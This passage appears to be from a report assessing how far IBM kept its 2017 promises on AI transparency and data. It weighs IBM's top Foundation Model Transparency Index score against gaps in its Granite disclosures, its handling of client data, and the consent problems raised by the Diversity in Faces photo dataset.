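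Outsiders have since been able to check part of that claim. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Its 100 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave IBM 95 out of 100, the best score among 13 companies, which averaged just under 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, and that its score is the highest in the index's three editions.

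The disclosures behind the score are detailed. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names the five largest public sources of training data for Granite, its family of language models, including the web collection FineWeb and two collections of code. It also names four suppliers of licensed data and the crawler it uses to collect web pages. It estimates that 40 percent of the material concerns finance and business, and that 80 percent of the non-code text is in English. This goes a long way towards fulfilling IBM's 2017 promise to make clear the major sources of data.

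IBM's disclosures have gaps, some of which still earned points under the scoring rules. IBM does not release the training data itself, citing licence restrictions, and some of the datasets it compiled are not available anywhere. It earned a point for stating that a contract prevented it from revealing what it paid one supplier. It earned three more, on the sources, instructions and working conditions behind new human-made data, by answering that it had not acquired any. Yet IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes working with two outside firms, DataForce and Defined.ai, to collect safety data and more varied examples. People at Defined.ai produced some of the data for add-ons to Granite. The two accounts may concern different models, but anyone relying on the score would not learn about those workers.

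IBM Research also says that its staff "avoided copyrighted content". That is hard to reconcile with training on large collections of web pages, most of which are under copyright. IBM also generated some of its training text with other companies' models, including two from Mistral, a French company that Wan and colleagues place among their three lowest scorers. IBM can document the text it generated with those models, but not everything they were trained on.

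A high score also partly reflects a company's effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged with the index scored considerably higher, and that the top three all sold mainly to businesses. IBM has a commercial reason to be open, since its clients want to know what they are buying, but its disclosures are just as useful whatever the motive. They do not explain why a system refused someone a loan, and IBM's position on that kind of transparency is still roughly the one Luke gave.

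### Whose data did IBM promise to protect?

In 2017 it was unclear whom Rometty meant by "creators" when she said that data and insights belong to their creators. IBM clarified this in December 2018, in an article for British officials published by Civil Service World (2018). It said that government data, and any insights IBM's cloud or AI produced from it, belonged to the government. So the creator is the client, not the citizen whom a record describes.

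Most of the evidence suggests that IBM has kept to what it told the committee about clients' data. IBM says in its principles that it will use a client's data only if the client agrees, and only for the purposes in the contract. It has also told Stanford CRFM that it does not train Granite on the prompts that customers type into watsonx, its AI platform. This is IBM's own account, but it is specific and matches the platform's published terms.

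The people with least protection were those who had never dealt with IBM. The Civil Service World article also told officials that IBM had made available the largest annotated dataset for detecting and correcting bias in facial analysis. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for nearly a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The purpose was good, because facial recognition trained on a narrow range of faces makes more mistakes with everyone else. But in March NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use and did not know about it. IBM replied that it had taken care to comply with privacy principles, that only verified researchers could have the dataset, and that people could opt out, though people who didn't know they were in the dataset could not do so.

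IBM's promise about clients' data did not cover these people, so the company did not break it. The photographers were "creators" in the ordinary sense, and had put their pictures online under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. Those licences deal with copyright and do not record the consent of the people photographed, such as wedding guests. Luke had told the Lords that opening up data had to respect individuals' privacy as well as customers' commercial interests. IBM's handling of the photographs is hard to defend by that broader standard.
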